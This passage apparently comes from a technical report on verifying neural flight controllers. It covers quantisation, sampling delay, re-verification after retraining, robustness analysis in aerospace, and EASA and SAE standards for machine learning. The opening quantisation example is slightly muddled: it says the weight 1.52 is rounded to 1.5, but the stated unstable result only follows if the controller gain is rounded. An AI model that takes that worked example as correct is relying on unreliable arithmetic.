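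Quantisation, which stores weights or signals in fewer bits to save memory and time, can cause larger errors. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.52x + u and the controller is u = -1.53x, so the certified loop is x' = -0.01x. Rounding the weight to the nearest sixteenth gives 1.5, and the loop becomes x' = 0.02x, which is unstable. Engineers should therefore quantise the controller first and then verify the quantised version. Jia and Rinard point out that quantisation can also help, because if the permitted values are far enough apart, the software can round each result to the correct value and remove the numerical error entirely.

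Timing can invalidate a certificate even if the weights don't change. A continuous-time proof may assume that the controller reacts instantly, whereas a computer measures the state only once every period T and holds its command in between. For the plant x' = x + u with u = -2x, each period multiplies the state by 2 - e^T, so the loop is stable only if T is below ln 3, or about 1.10. If computation also delays each command by one period, the limit falls to ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Since a larger network takes longer to evaluate, the proof should include the sampling period and delay.

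Retraining voids the certificate even if the new network performs identically on the test data, because the network may have a new, narrow flaw that those data miss. The engineer has to verify the new weights, which can be routine for small networks. Verifying the eight-unit pendulum controller, for example, took less than half an hour. Jia and Rinard warn that changes to the inference code or number format can also invalidate a guarantee, so the engineer has to repeat the verification after those changes too.

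### How aerospace engineers combine analysis and simulation

Before a highly manoeuvrable aircraft can fly, its manufacturer has to show the authorities that the flight controller works throughout the permitted range of speeds, altitudes and loads. Bates and colleagues report that the usual method in Europe at the time of their study was to set every uncertain parameter to its upper or lower limit, check all the combinations, and repeat this over a grid of flight conditions. Where the controller failed a criterion, engineers might restrict how the aircraft could fly. The number of combinations doubles with each added parameter, and the worst case may lie between the points they check.

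Bates and colleagues compared the corner method with μ analysis on a model of a Harrier, a jet that can take off and land vertically, with five uncertain parameters. Both methods found that the aircraft met the eigenvalue requirement at all seven flight conditions. But for the stability margins, the worst case at three of the conditions wasn't at a corner of the parameter box. At one of them, the worst-case moment of inertia and centre of gravity were only 9% and 14% of the way from nominal to their limits. The corner method put both at their limits and overestimated the margin.

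The μ analysis also had gaps. It used 100 frequencies, so it could have missed a narrow peak, and its model left out how the uncertain parameters affect the linearisation. It was faster than the corner method only when Δ had more than eight entries.

Martin and colleagues propose using such an analysis to choose cases for nonlinear simulation. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Build a linear-fractional model and check it against the simulator.
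2. Rank the uncertain parameters by their effect on stability or performance, and keep those that account for 90% of the total.
3. Use μ analysis to find the worst combination of these parameters, then improve it with a local search over all of them.
4. Run that combination in the nonlinear simulator.

For MetOp-SG, the ranking reduced 20 parameters to at most six for each requirement. Around one axis, μ analysis gave a worst-case gain margin of 13.24 dB, compared with 15.06 dB for the nominal satellite. The local search over all 20 parameters then found a case with 12.99 dB, so the μ analysis result was not a guarantee for the full uncertainty set. The true worst case could be lower still, because a local search can miss worse cases. The requirement is only 6 dB, so the difference hardly matters here, but it could matter for a controller that barely passes.

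The final simulation includes effects that the linear model leaves out, such as actuator limits. If the satellite fails, the engineers have a concrete case to investigate, but even if it passes, the nonlinear model may have a different worst case. Engineers could use the same procedure for a neural controller and also simulate the counterexamples and near-failures that a verifier finds.

### What regulators ask for

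The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its general rules for learned components. Slides that NASA prepared in 2021 list the lack of robustness guarantees among the main challenges in EASA's first guidelines. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

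In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. The draft is more relevant to the neural controllers discussed here, but it is still under consultation and is not binding. EASA has already applied its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

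In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects, including verification and validation, robustness testing, control of the training data, configuration control and monitoring in service. Regulators should also ask whether the validation covers abnormal and edge cases. A worst-case certificate could contribute to this evidence, but EASA doesn't offer in the paper to accept one in place of testing.

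The industry standard in preparation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is narrower. It will give guidelines for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The two organizations' joint committee, G-34/WG-114, presented a draft at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting in August 2025 and aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026. The draft was not an FAA rule.

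The first issue covers only supervised learning, with weights that stay fixed in service. It also excludes functions above design assurance level C, on a scale from A (potentially catastrophic failures) to E (failures with no effect on safety). A network trained to imitate an optimal controller could therefore qualify, but only for functions at level C or below. The slides make no exception for a network with a proven worst-case bound. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

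The standard will not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning until a later issue. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target date for a report on what the standard would need to cover them.
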